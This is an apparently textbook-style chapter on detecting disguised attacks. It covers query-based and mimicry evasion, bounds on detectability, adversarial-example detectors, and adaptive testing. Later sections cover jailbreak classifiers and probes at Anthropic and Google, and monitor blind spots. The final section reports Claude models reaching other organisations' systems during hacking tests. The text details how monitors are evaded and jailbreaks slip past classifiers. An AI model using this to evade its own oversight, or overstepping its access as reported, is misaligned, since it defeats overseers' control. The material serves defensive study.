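An adversary rarely knows the detector as well as this model assumes. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much he could find out by trial and error. Their adversary has one event that the detector flags and one that it accepts, and he can submit others to see the verdict. If *x*ᵃ is the event he would ideally carry out and *a*_i is the price of changing feature *i* by one unit, the cost of carrying out *x* instead is

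*a(x)* = sum over all features of *a*_i × |*x*_i − *x*ᵃ_i|

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest *a(x)* of any event that the detector accepts. Lowd and Meek studied linear detectors, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. They proved that, for features such as duration or volume, the adversary can get as close to this minimum as he wants with a manageable number of tries. He needs few tries per feature because each verdict can halve the range that contains the detector's limit, so seven verdicts locate the limit to within 1% of the original range.

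If the features are all yes-or-no and equally hard to change, the adversary is guaranteed to find a disguise that takes at most twice the minimum number of changes. He doesn't need to reconstruct the detector, or even know whether a particular feature can ever affect the verdict, which may be computationally infeasible to determine.

### Mimicry

In intrusion detection, an attack disguised as normal activity is called a mimicry attack. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto studied detectors that record the requests a program makes to the operating system and flag short sequences that never occurred in normal use. An attacker can usually carry out an attack in many ways, some of which produce only sequences the detector has recorded as normal. Wagner and Soto reworked an existing attack on a file-transfer server to produce only such sequences, and a well-known research detector no longer flagged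 it.

The detector correctly identified which sequences were normal, but its features didn't capture what made the attack harmful. Its success against the original attack was therefore no evidence that it would catch a disguised version.

### A limit on every detector

How well any detector can do against a disguise depends on how closely the disguised behaviour matches normal behaviour. Normal sessions follow a distribution *P*, and disguised sessions follow a distribution *Q*. Every detector flags some set *A* of possible sessions. Its false-alarm rate *f* is *P(A)*, the probability that a normal session falls in *A*, and its detection rate *d* is *Q(A)*, the probability that a disguised session does.

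The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any set of sessions:

TV = maximum over all sets *A* of |*Q(A)* − *P(A)*|

The set that the detector flags can't have a larger gap than the maximum, so *d* − *f* is at most TV, or

*d* ≤ *f* + TV

The limit holds for every algorithm and any amount of training data. If the disguise is perfect, TV is 0 and the detector does no better than flagging sessions at random. If disguised and normal sessions never overlap, TV is 1 and the limit doesn't constrain the detector.

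If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and the total variation distance is 0.05, the detection rate can be at most 5.1%. If all 20 harmful sessions at the online service were disguised this well, the developer would catch at most about one a day, among 1,000 false alarms.

If the total variation distance between normal and disguised sessions is 0.05, a detector with few false alarms might catch about 5% of the disguised sessions or far fewer, depending on how they differ from normal ones. If 5% of disguised sessions contain something that never occurs in normal ones, and the rest look normal, a rule that flags it catches that 5% with no false alarms. But suppose the disguise leaves every session slightly unusual, so that scores follow a bell curve and disguised sessions score an eighth of a standard deviation higher on average. The distance is still 0.05, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the best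 possible detector catches only 0.15% of disguised sessions.

*P* and *Q* describe only what the detector records about each session, so the developer can raise the limit by recording something new. For example, a thief who perfectly copies a clerk's hours, programs and reading speed may still be unable to answer a phone call to the clerk.

### Why repetition gives a disguise away

A difference too small to notice in one action can become noticeable over many. The usual measure of how evidence builds up is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*. It is the average, over disguised actions, of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio *Q*/*P*. When actions are independent, their divergences add up, so *n* actions have a divergence of *nD*. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the total variation distance between whole sequences of actions:

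TV ≤ √(*nD*/2)

The table uses a divergence of 0.0001 per action and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per user. The last column gives the best possible detection rate for one example, in which the scores of actions follow a bell curve and the disguise raises the average score by 0.014 standard deviations.

| Disguised actions | Highest possible TV | Highest possible detection rate | Detection rate in the example |
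|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 7.2% | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 71% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | no limit | no limit | 92% |

Pinsker's inequality limits how well a detector can perform but doesn't guarantee that any detector will reach that limit. In the example, the disguise eventually fails, but much later than the earliest point the limit allows.

The low base rate delays detection further. If four of the service's 200,000 users are thieves, the odds that a given user is a thief are 1 to 49,999. A divergence of 0.0001 multiplies those odds by about 1.0001 per action on average, so 10,000 actions multiply them by about 2.7. It takes roughly 108,000 actions to make the odds even.

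A thief can use the same arithmetic to decide how much to steal. Suppose a share ε of his actions are harmful reads of customer records, the rest are ordinary work, and honest users occasionally make similar reads. For small ε, the divergence per action is about *c*ε², where *c* is a constant, because the divergence has its minimum, zero, when ε is zero. To keep his total risk fixed over *n* actions, the thief must keep *nc*ε² fixed, so ε must shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. The number of harmful reads, *n*ε, then grows in proportion to √*n*.

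If an attacker accepts the risk of making ten harmful reads in 100 actions, he can make 100 in 10,000 actions at the same risk, or 1,000 in a million. He steals more in total by being patient, but the harmful share of his actions falls from 10% to 0.1%. Communications engineers call this the square-root law. A sender who hides a message in background noise can keep a watcher unsure whether he is sending anything only if he limits the number of bits to an amount proportional to the square root of the number of times he uses the channel.

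The law fails if honest users never make such reads, because a single one then exposes the thief. It also fails, but in the thief's favour, if the watcher doesn't know exactly what is normal. If honest users' rate of such reads drifts up and down by 1% of all actions, a thief who stays within that range may never be detected, however long he continues.

### Ten detectors of altered images

Much of the experimental evidence on evasion concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network misclassify them. In images, the changes are often too small for people to see. After failing to make networks classify such images correctly, many researchers tried to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against three attackers. One didn't know there was a detector, one knew how it worked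 but had to train a copy on other data, and one knew everything about it.

The attacker who knew everything could evade all ten detectors. Against the attacker who didn't know about them, six were also much less effective than their developers believed, because he used a stronger attack than the developers had. One detector, a second neural network that took the first network's internal activity as input, caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% with a false-alarm rate of 28%. Carlini and Wagner then designed the attack to fool both networks, which made the detector useless.

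Another detector checked for unusual patterns of variation in pictures of handwritten digits. It worked, but Carlini and Wagner found that it mainly detected changes to the borders, where the original pixels are nearly always exactly zero. An attacker could evade it by leaving the border alone, and colour photographs had no such difference to detect. A third detector, a density method, flagged images that fell in sparse regions of the network's features. In photographs, 80% of the altered images fell in denser regions than their originals.

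These experiments are nearly ten years old and used small images. An attacker also gives up nothing by changing a few pixels, whereas a thief who copies less data has less to sell. But the experiments showed that a property shared by all known attacks may only reflect how people happened to make them.

### Tramèr's reduction

Five years later, Tramèr found a way to judge such detectors without attacking them (*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, 2022). He defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance *e* on an image if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance *e*.

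Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance *e*/2 and never rejects an image. The classifier first runs the detector on the altered image and, if the detector accepts it, uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within *e*/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that image.

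The search always succeeds, because the original image is within *e*/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within *e*/2 of the altered one, so it is at most *e* from the original. Within that distance, any label the detector gives is correct. For the same reason, a code that can detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

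The search would take far too long in practice, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, so researchers can compare claims about detectors with the better-tested results for classifiers. One detector's developers claimed an accuracy of 75% against changes of up to 2.9 units. If so, a slow classifier could reach 75% at 1.45 units, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

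The theorem doesn't prove these claims false, because they could be true if unlimited computing time made robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts this, because the evidence suggests that classifiers lack data rather than computing power, but he leaves the question open.

The theorem does not show that detection is hopeless, because a detector can still handle changes twice as large as a classifier can. Defences with mathematical guarantees come close to this ratio. For example, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes up to a certain size, and one detector had 37% for changes up to twice that size.

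The proof may also not apply to thieves. It assumes a distance that is the same in both directions and never made shorter by a detour. The effort needed to disguise a session may not meet these conditions, since adding harmless activity is easier than removing the copying. The theorem also concerns normal inputs that someone has altered, whereas the thief's session is harmful from the start.

### Costly features, secrecy and random inspection

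The most direct defence is to measure things that an attacker can't change without giving up some of what he wants. The border of a digit is a poor feature because he loses nothing by leaving it alone. The amount of data copied is a better one because a thief can reduce it only by stealing less.

Making one feature more expensive to fake raises the cost of evasion only until another disguise becomes cheaper. If connecting from the owner's network cost the thief $1,000 instead of $100, he would instead connect during the owner's usual hours and copy a tenth as much data per session, for $420. Evasion would cost him only $300 more, even though faking the network would cost $900 more. But he would need ten times as many sessions to steal the same amount of data, which would give the developer more chances to catch him.

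Keeping a detector secret gives limited protection, because an attacker may be able to build a copy and practise on it. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of an image detector on separate halves of the data and altered images to fool the first. These images also fooled the second 98% of the time. They had equal success against another detector when the attacker had only 5% of the training data and the defender had the rest. In both cases the attacker knew the detection method and had data of the same kind. A thief without access to the service's logs would find it harder to build a copy, but an employee might have that access.

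A thief without a copy of the detector can still learn by trial and error, as Lowd and Meek showed, if he can see its verdicts. If the service blocks every flagged session at once, he learns immediately whether each attempt was flagged. If reviewers act hours later, he learns less and may lose an account with each failed attempt, but the delay also gives him time to finish the theft. The developer can reasonably keep the detector's details secret, but she should test it as if the thief knew them.

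Random inspection works even against a perfect disguise, because the choice of sessions doesn't depend on how they look. To have an even chance of inspecting at least one of a thief's 100 sessions, the developer has to inspect 0.69% of all sessions, or about 6,900 a day. At ten minutes each, that would take 144 reviewers.

Inspection is practical for small, risky groups of sessions. Inspecting a random one in ten of the 500 daily sessions that use the old file-transfer program takes one person about a day. A thief who used the program 20 times would have an 88% chance of having at least one session inspected. He could switch to another program, but that might be slower.

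The inspector also has to recognise the theft. If the session looks normal in the log, she needs other evidence, such as the account owner's word that he was on holiday. The total variation limit for logged sessions doesn't apply to evidence from outside the log.

Randomness inside the detector is a less reliable defence. The hardest of the ten image detectors to evade ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose results varied. Carlini and Wagner evaded it by finding changes to the images that worked under many random settings at once. In colour photographs, the changes had to be about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

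### Pooling evidence over time

Long records help a defender catch someone who repeats disguised actions, but only if she can tell which actions belong to the same person. In the bell-curve example, a thief who carries out 10,000 disguised actions on one account has a 4.7% chance of detection. If he spreads them over 100 accounts, the chance for each account is only 0.16%. The chance that at least one account raises an alarm is about 15%, but it would be nearly 10% for 100 honest accounts, so an alarm is very weak evidence of theft. To combine the evidence, the defender has to link the accounts through something else they share, such as a payment card.

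Pooling also takes time. At 50 actions a day, the thief needs 200 days to carry out 10,000 actions, and in that time normal behaviour will probably change by more than the disguised actions differ from it. Repetition never exposes a thief who copies everything in one night, although he has less room to disguise what he is doing.

### Batch tests

A batch test, like SPARKER, compares a group of recent events with a harmless reference group. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for altered images. The test measures how widely the images' features are spread and how much adding random noise to the images changes those features. The researchers set the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two groups together and recalculating the difference, which keeps the false-alarm rate for harmless batches at about 5% or less.

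The new test did much better than the older batch test that Carlini and Wagner examined, which couldn't detect altered photographs even in a set of 10,000. It detected essentially every batch of ten altered images from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Zhou and colleagues then designed an attack to fool the classifier while keeping the test's measurements close to normal. The test still detected 82% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. The detection rate for the measure of spread alone fell from 100% to 19% for batches of ten, so most of the robustness came from combining it with the response to noise.

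Those batches contained only altered images. The test detected only 35% of batches that mixed 10 altered images with 40 ordinary ones, even though the attack was not designed to evade the test. An attacker can therefore hide by sending ordinary inputs between harmful ones, though this slows the attack.

Batches drawn from all traffic would be useless at the online service. A day's sessions make 20,000 batches of 50, and at most 20 of those batches contain a harmful session, but a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The developer would have to group sessions by account or some other link and use a much stricter threshold, which requires larger batches. The test detects differences between groups whether or not an attack caused them, so harmless changes can also set it off.

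### Training on disguised examples

In adversarial training, the developer creates disguised attacks, labels them correctly and trains the detector on them. One round of this isn't enough. Carlini and Wagner tested a network trained to recognise altered digits as a separate class. It recognised 98.5% of new altered digits made to fool the original network. When they aimed the same attack at the retrained network, every attempt succeeded, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than for the original network. The developer would need to attack each retrained version and train again, and even then she would know only about the attacks she had tried.

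In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) used a related method to guard against tampered measurements in models that predict blood sugar, deaths and sepsis. They trained anomaly detectors on the patients whose data an attack distorted least, and added tampered records from those patients. They call this outlier exposure, the term Hendrycks and colleagues used for training with unrelated images.

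Compared with training on every patient's normal data, the method raised the detection rate by an average of 16.2% in relative terms when the attacker had limited knowledge of the prediction model, and by 3.93% when the attacker had full knowledge. Neither attacker knew about the anomaly detector, so the experiment covers only the weakest of Carlini and Wagner's three attackers. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector might lower the detection rate, and leave that test for later.

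The gains were also uneven. Against one of the stronger attacks, the average detection rate was 62%, compared with 65% for detectors trained on all patients with tampered records added. For one nearest-neighbour detector, precision fell from 60% to 39% in the test where the attacker had full knowledge of the prediction model. Elnawawy and colleagues also set several detectors to flag about half of their training data, which suited experiments with equal numbers of normal and tampered records. At the online service, that setting would produce around half a million alarms a day.

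### Running an adaptive test

In an adaptive test, the testers know the defence and design their attacks to defeat it. The developer should first write down what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, she might give the testers a clerk's account and full access to the detector's code and threshold, then ask them to copy 10,000 customer records within a month. A similar test of AI companies' misuse classifiers is called red-teaming.

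She should set the threshold before the test to fit her alarm budget. Otherwise the detector might pass only by raising more alarms than anyone could review. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the service, that would mean 10,000 false alarms a day, so she also needs the detection rate at a much lower false-alarm rate.

The testers can start with the strongest existing attacks, unchanged. If these fail, they can design an attack that does the harm while keeping its score below the threshold. If the detector is a cascade, the attack has to get past only one stage. The testers also need to check that each disguised attack still works, since a session that avoids an alarm by copying nothing is not a successful evasion.

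A failed attack can make a weak detector look robust, so testers have to find out whether the detector is strong or the attack is weak. Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for the detector that switched off random parts of the network, but the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that the quantity the attack tried to reduce varied too much in size for its search to work. After they changed that quantity, 98% of attempts succeeded.

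Testers can check the strength of their attack by relaxing its limits until evasion ought to be easy. Tramèr describes a detector of altered digits whose developers designed an attack specifically for it and reported that the detector missed at most 5% of the altered images. The developers had allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could swap one digit for another, so their attack must have been far from the best available. At the online service, the testers could start with the clerk's own ordinary sessions, which should raise almost no alarms, and then add the theft a little at a time to find out where detection begins.

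A single successful evasion proves that the detector can be evaded, but failed attempts prove much less, however many there are. Catching 300 randomly chosen attacks would rule out a miss rate above 1%, but a tester's 300 failed attempts are not a random sample of what attackers will do, because a real attacker will keep looking for a method that works and then use only that one.

She should therefore report how much effort the testers made, what access they had and the cheapest disguise they found. If they got past the detector for $420, the minimal adversarial cost is at most $420, and a better tester might do it for less. For a detector that adds up points, she can also calculate a lower limit, like the $53 for the thief. Nobody knows how to calculate a useful one for most neural networks. Both limits apply only to the version tested, so she has to repeat the test after retraining.

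## Monitoring AI services for misuse by their users

Suppose the online service is a chatbot built on a language model. It handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, each consisting of a user's message and the model's answer. In 20 of them, the user wants help with something dangerous, such as making a chemical weapon. The company has trained the model to refuse these requests, but some users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. The company therefore runs the model alongside a monitor that can block an exchange or send it to a reviewer.

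The earlier difficulties all apply here. Dangerous requests are rare, the AI company has few confirmed examples to train on, and people change their jailbreaks when the old ones stop working. But the company has two advantages over a bank or a network operator. It can use a language model to write realistic examples of misuse, and it can read the internal activity of the model that answers the user.

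### Training on examples written from rules

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied on the first advantage. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules naming restricted and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, restricted topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted topics include high-school chemistry and common medications.

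A language model with no refusal training then writes requests on every topic and answers them. Software produces more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks. The researchers train two classifiers on this text and on harmless text from contractors. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

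This method gets round the shortage of real cases because the number of examples no longer depends on how many dangerous requests people have sent or reviewers have recognised. Each example is already labelled, since the rule used to generate it determines whether it is harmful. When a new danger appears, researchers can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for attacks. The permitted topics supply harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, so the classifier learns to tell the two apart.

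Like other artificial anomalies, the training examples are still a guess at what harmful requests look like. Somebody has to think of each topic first, and attackers may use a disguise that the researchers didn't include. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. The model guarded by the classifiers refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. This is good evidence that the classifiers learned more than a list of known tricks, although the researchers also chose the attacks used in the test.

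### Two systems from 2025

Anthropic's best-known figures from 2025 come from two systems, the first of which was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a domain. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attempt (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical to deploy.

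The second system covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The evidence that it resists attacks comes from the automated test with the 95% result, because the paid attackers had worked on the prototype. A version with the improved training methods and the wider weapons rules refused about 1.74% of traffic, so covering only chemical weapons probably explains much of the second system's small increase in refusals. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also distinguishes the prototype from the later system.

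Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration with eight levels. The Decoder (2025) reported that one participant passed all eight within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages. Four people eventually passed every level, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need help with many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The prototype's most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step would get through a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time. Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His objection is strongest for an attacker who already knows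 most of the process and lacks one step. The 0.6% figure also holds only if the attacker can't retry or find the missing steps elsewhere.

### The 2026 cascade

In further tests, attackers got past the two classifiers by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked harmful on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so they built a cascade whose first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the next stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that passes on about 5.5%.

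A probe is a small classifier that reads a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. This takes little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

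Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label describes a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token as it appears. Suppose two answers share the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful, so the opening hardly counts. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

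For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the scores of the probe and a language-model classifier, both expressed as the logarithm of the odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two parts work better together than either does alone because their rankings of jailbreak attempts differ more than those of two language-model classifiers do. This comparison covers only jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show whether the two parts also flag different harmless exchanges.

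The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Share of production traffic refused |
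|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The new architecture accounts for only a small part of the fall in refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for the final system. When they rebuilt the older design for the new tests, it refused 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude.

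### How many of the flags can be correct

The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a December 2025 trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, it would produce 500 flags a day at a service with 1,000,000 daily exchanges. If only 20 of the million exchanges were harmful, precision couldn't exceed 20/500, or 4%, even if the system caught them all. At a rate of 0.38%, there would be 3,800 flags and precision couldn't exceed about 0.5%.

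Anthropic's precision may be higher, because the 0.05% includes correct refusals and nobody outside the company knows how many dangerous requests it receives. If 200 in every million exchanges were dangerous, precision could reach 40%. The refusal rate alone isn't enough to calculate precision, and it contains no information about the attacks the system missed.

Low precision matters less when a flag only blocks an answer. At 4% precision, 480 people a day would get an unjustified refusal, which is annoying but requires no reviewer time. If the company wanted to close accounts based on these flags, someone would have to check them first. At ten minutes each, checking the day's 500 flags would take 83 hours, a day's work for more than ten people.

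### What the red-teaming can show

Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. That is far more effort than most developers of detectors devote to adaptive attacks, but the testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the new system against the older design with confidence. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, which is above the rate measured for the older design. If the two systems were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about 15% of the time.

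That calculation wrongly treats queries as independent trials of equal quality. A tester who sends thousands of careless messages lowers the vulnerability rate without making the system safer. The questions and payment rules also changed between rounds, and some reported discovery times are the testers' own estimates.

Results also depend on who does the testing. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic designed the systems, ran the programme and published the results. Its figures are evidence that testers like those in the programme need many hours to find an attack, but they can't establish how many attacks exist or how long a better-equipped group would need.

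The 2025 test also revealed faults outside the classifiers. A software error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the automatic grading, for example with long answers that mentioned many of the expected terms but gave little practical help.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

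A jailbreaker who disguises a request may get a worse answer, much as a thief who disguises a session may have to steal less. Cunningham and colleagues measured the drop in answer quality with Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly when they asked plainly, but 32.3% under one kind of obfuscation and 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the first kind of obfuscation removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

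These results give only an upper limit on how much of the model's ability an attacker must sacrifice. The second disguise reduced that ability much less than the first, so Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find others that preserve even more of it.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are harder to separate from ordinary use than requests about chemical weapons, because they can closely resemble requests from security engineers or programmers.

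The researchers' main problem was input length. Users can give Gemini about a million tokens, but training on such inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers wanted a probe that would learn from short inputs and work on long ones. Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens fails on long inputs. If a probe gives each of an attack's 100 tokens a score of 5 and each of the 999,900 harmless tokens around it a score of −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless input. A standard attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88% of attacks in long inputs.

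The selected probe averages the scores within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, that would be 5, however long the rest of the input is. The probe missed 3% of the long attacks. But taking a maximum can multiply false alarms, because a long input has about a million windows and any one of them can set off the detector. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs, while another design based on maxima flagged 82%.

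To test on data that differed from the training data, Kramár and colleagues trained on harmless traffic from one Google product, tested on traffic from another, and added conversations that became malicious only after several turns. The selected probe missed 9% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over a conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise them. It also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, which would mean 7,000 false alarms per million such requests.

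Because attacks are rare, they chose the threshold by giving a rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests the same weight as a rise of ten points in the miss rate. At the online service, one point is 10,000 false alarms and ten points are two missed attacks, so one miss counts as much as 5,000 false alarms.

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, unlike Anthropic's, the probe's score alone determines the result when it is very low or very high, and a language model classifies only the cases in between. With about 8% of inputs going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the measured error was lower than for either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. Google has used this work to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

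### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A monitor can also look beyond misuse for any conversation in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as one about medical treatment or investments. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise such conversations, using synthetic examples for training and mostly real ones for testing.

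The probes had an average AUC above 0.91 and needed about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and they suggest using probes as a first filter.

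Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the best probe would have a precision of 98% on them. For misuse that occurs in 20 conversations in a million, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision of 0.09%.

The balanced data also affected their cascade, which sends the conversations with scores closest to the median to a language model, on the assumption that these are the uncertain ones. That works when half the conversations are positive. At the online service, where one exchange in 50,000 is harmful, exchanges near the median are clearly harmless, so the language model would review them needlessly.

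Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the intended setting improved the probes noticeably, so a company can adapt a probe without a large labelled dataset. But the probes sometimes reacted to single words. One rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the researchers deleted "emergency".

### Catching what the model already refuses

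A monitor's reliance on blunt wording to spot harmful requests is a more serious weakness if the model relies on it too, because both then tend to miss the same requests. When the model refuses a harmful request, the user gets no help even if the monitor misses it. Suppose the model refuses 16 of 20 harmful requests, and the monitor flags 15 of those 16 and one of the other four. The monitor detects 80% of the harmful requests but prevents only one harmful answer.

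*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026) measured this overlap. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and used a language model to prepare three versions of each, which had the same intent but differed in how explicit they were. In eight attempts at each version, the open model Gemma-4-31B answered at least once for 12 of the most explicit versions and 340 of the least explicit. Two automatic graders rated most of these answers harmful.

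Karne then tested seven monitors, including text classifiers and probes, with thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless messages. On the least explicit versions, each monitor's catch rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for requests the model refused as for requests it answered. The ratio was highest for Llama Guard 3, which caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. Most monitors still had an AUC above 0.85, so the usual summary measure did not reveal this gap.

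Using two monitors together hardly helped. The model refused 344 requests in their bluntest form but answered them in a softer one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best single monitor missed 153 of these requests. The best pair, in which either monitor could raise an alarm, missed 163 at the same combined rate. In most pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

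Karne traces the overlap to explicitness, which both the model and the monitors treat as a sign of harm. In one experiment, he shifted a monitor's activations by the average difference between blunt and indirect versions of requests, without changing the text. The monitor then flagged 100% of the requests the model had answered, up from 26%. It flagged 96% when the shift was calculated from harmless requests alone, so it was reacting largely to the style of the request.

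Karne reduced the problem by retraining the same monitor on harmful requests at all three levels of explicitness. It then caught 98% of the harmful requests that the model answered, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because every indirect example in its training data had been harmful. After he added harmless requests at the same three levels, that figure fell to 1.1%, and detection was 89%. The retrained monitor also flagged 9% of harmless questions that contained a violent word, such as one about how to "kill" a computer program, up from 0.4% before retraining.

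These results come from openly available monitors and single messages in English, so the ratios may not hold for Anthropic's or Google's systems. An alarm on a refused request also has some value if the company combines evidence over time, because a user who makes many such requests may later find one that works. But to learn how many harmful answers its monitor prevents, a company has to measure detection on the requests its own model answers.

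### Thresholds that don't transfer

Karne set his thresholds on 10,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. When he applied the same thresholds to another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages instead of the intended 1%. At a million exchanges a day, a developer who had planned for 10,000 flags would get 20,000 to 36,000, with no change in the monitor or in the number of attacks.

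Raising the thresholds until each monitor flagged 1% of the second collection reduced detection. One text classifier, Qwen3Guard, had missed 245 of the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. With the higher threshold, it missed 330.

The rate can also fall on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt 2025 design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on Anthropic's own traffic the two refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A company can instead measure the rate on its own recent traffic by running the monitor without blocking anything, as Anthropic did with its final system. Counting the flags requires no labels, and the company can repeat the count whenever it changes the model or opens the service to new users.

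## Monitoring AI agents for unauthorised behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run commands, read files or contact other computers. Its developer needs to know if it does something unauthorised, such as breaking into another company's server to look for an answer. A monitor for such behaviour watches the agent rather than its users.

### What changes when the AI system is the subject

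Confirmed cases are even rarer than attacks on the online service. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts (records of models' work) for more cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious. That is about one run in 69 million, compared with one harmful session in 50,000 at the online service.

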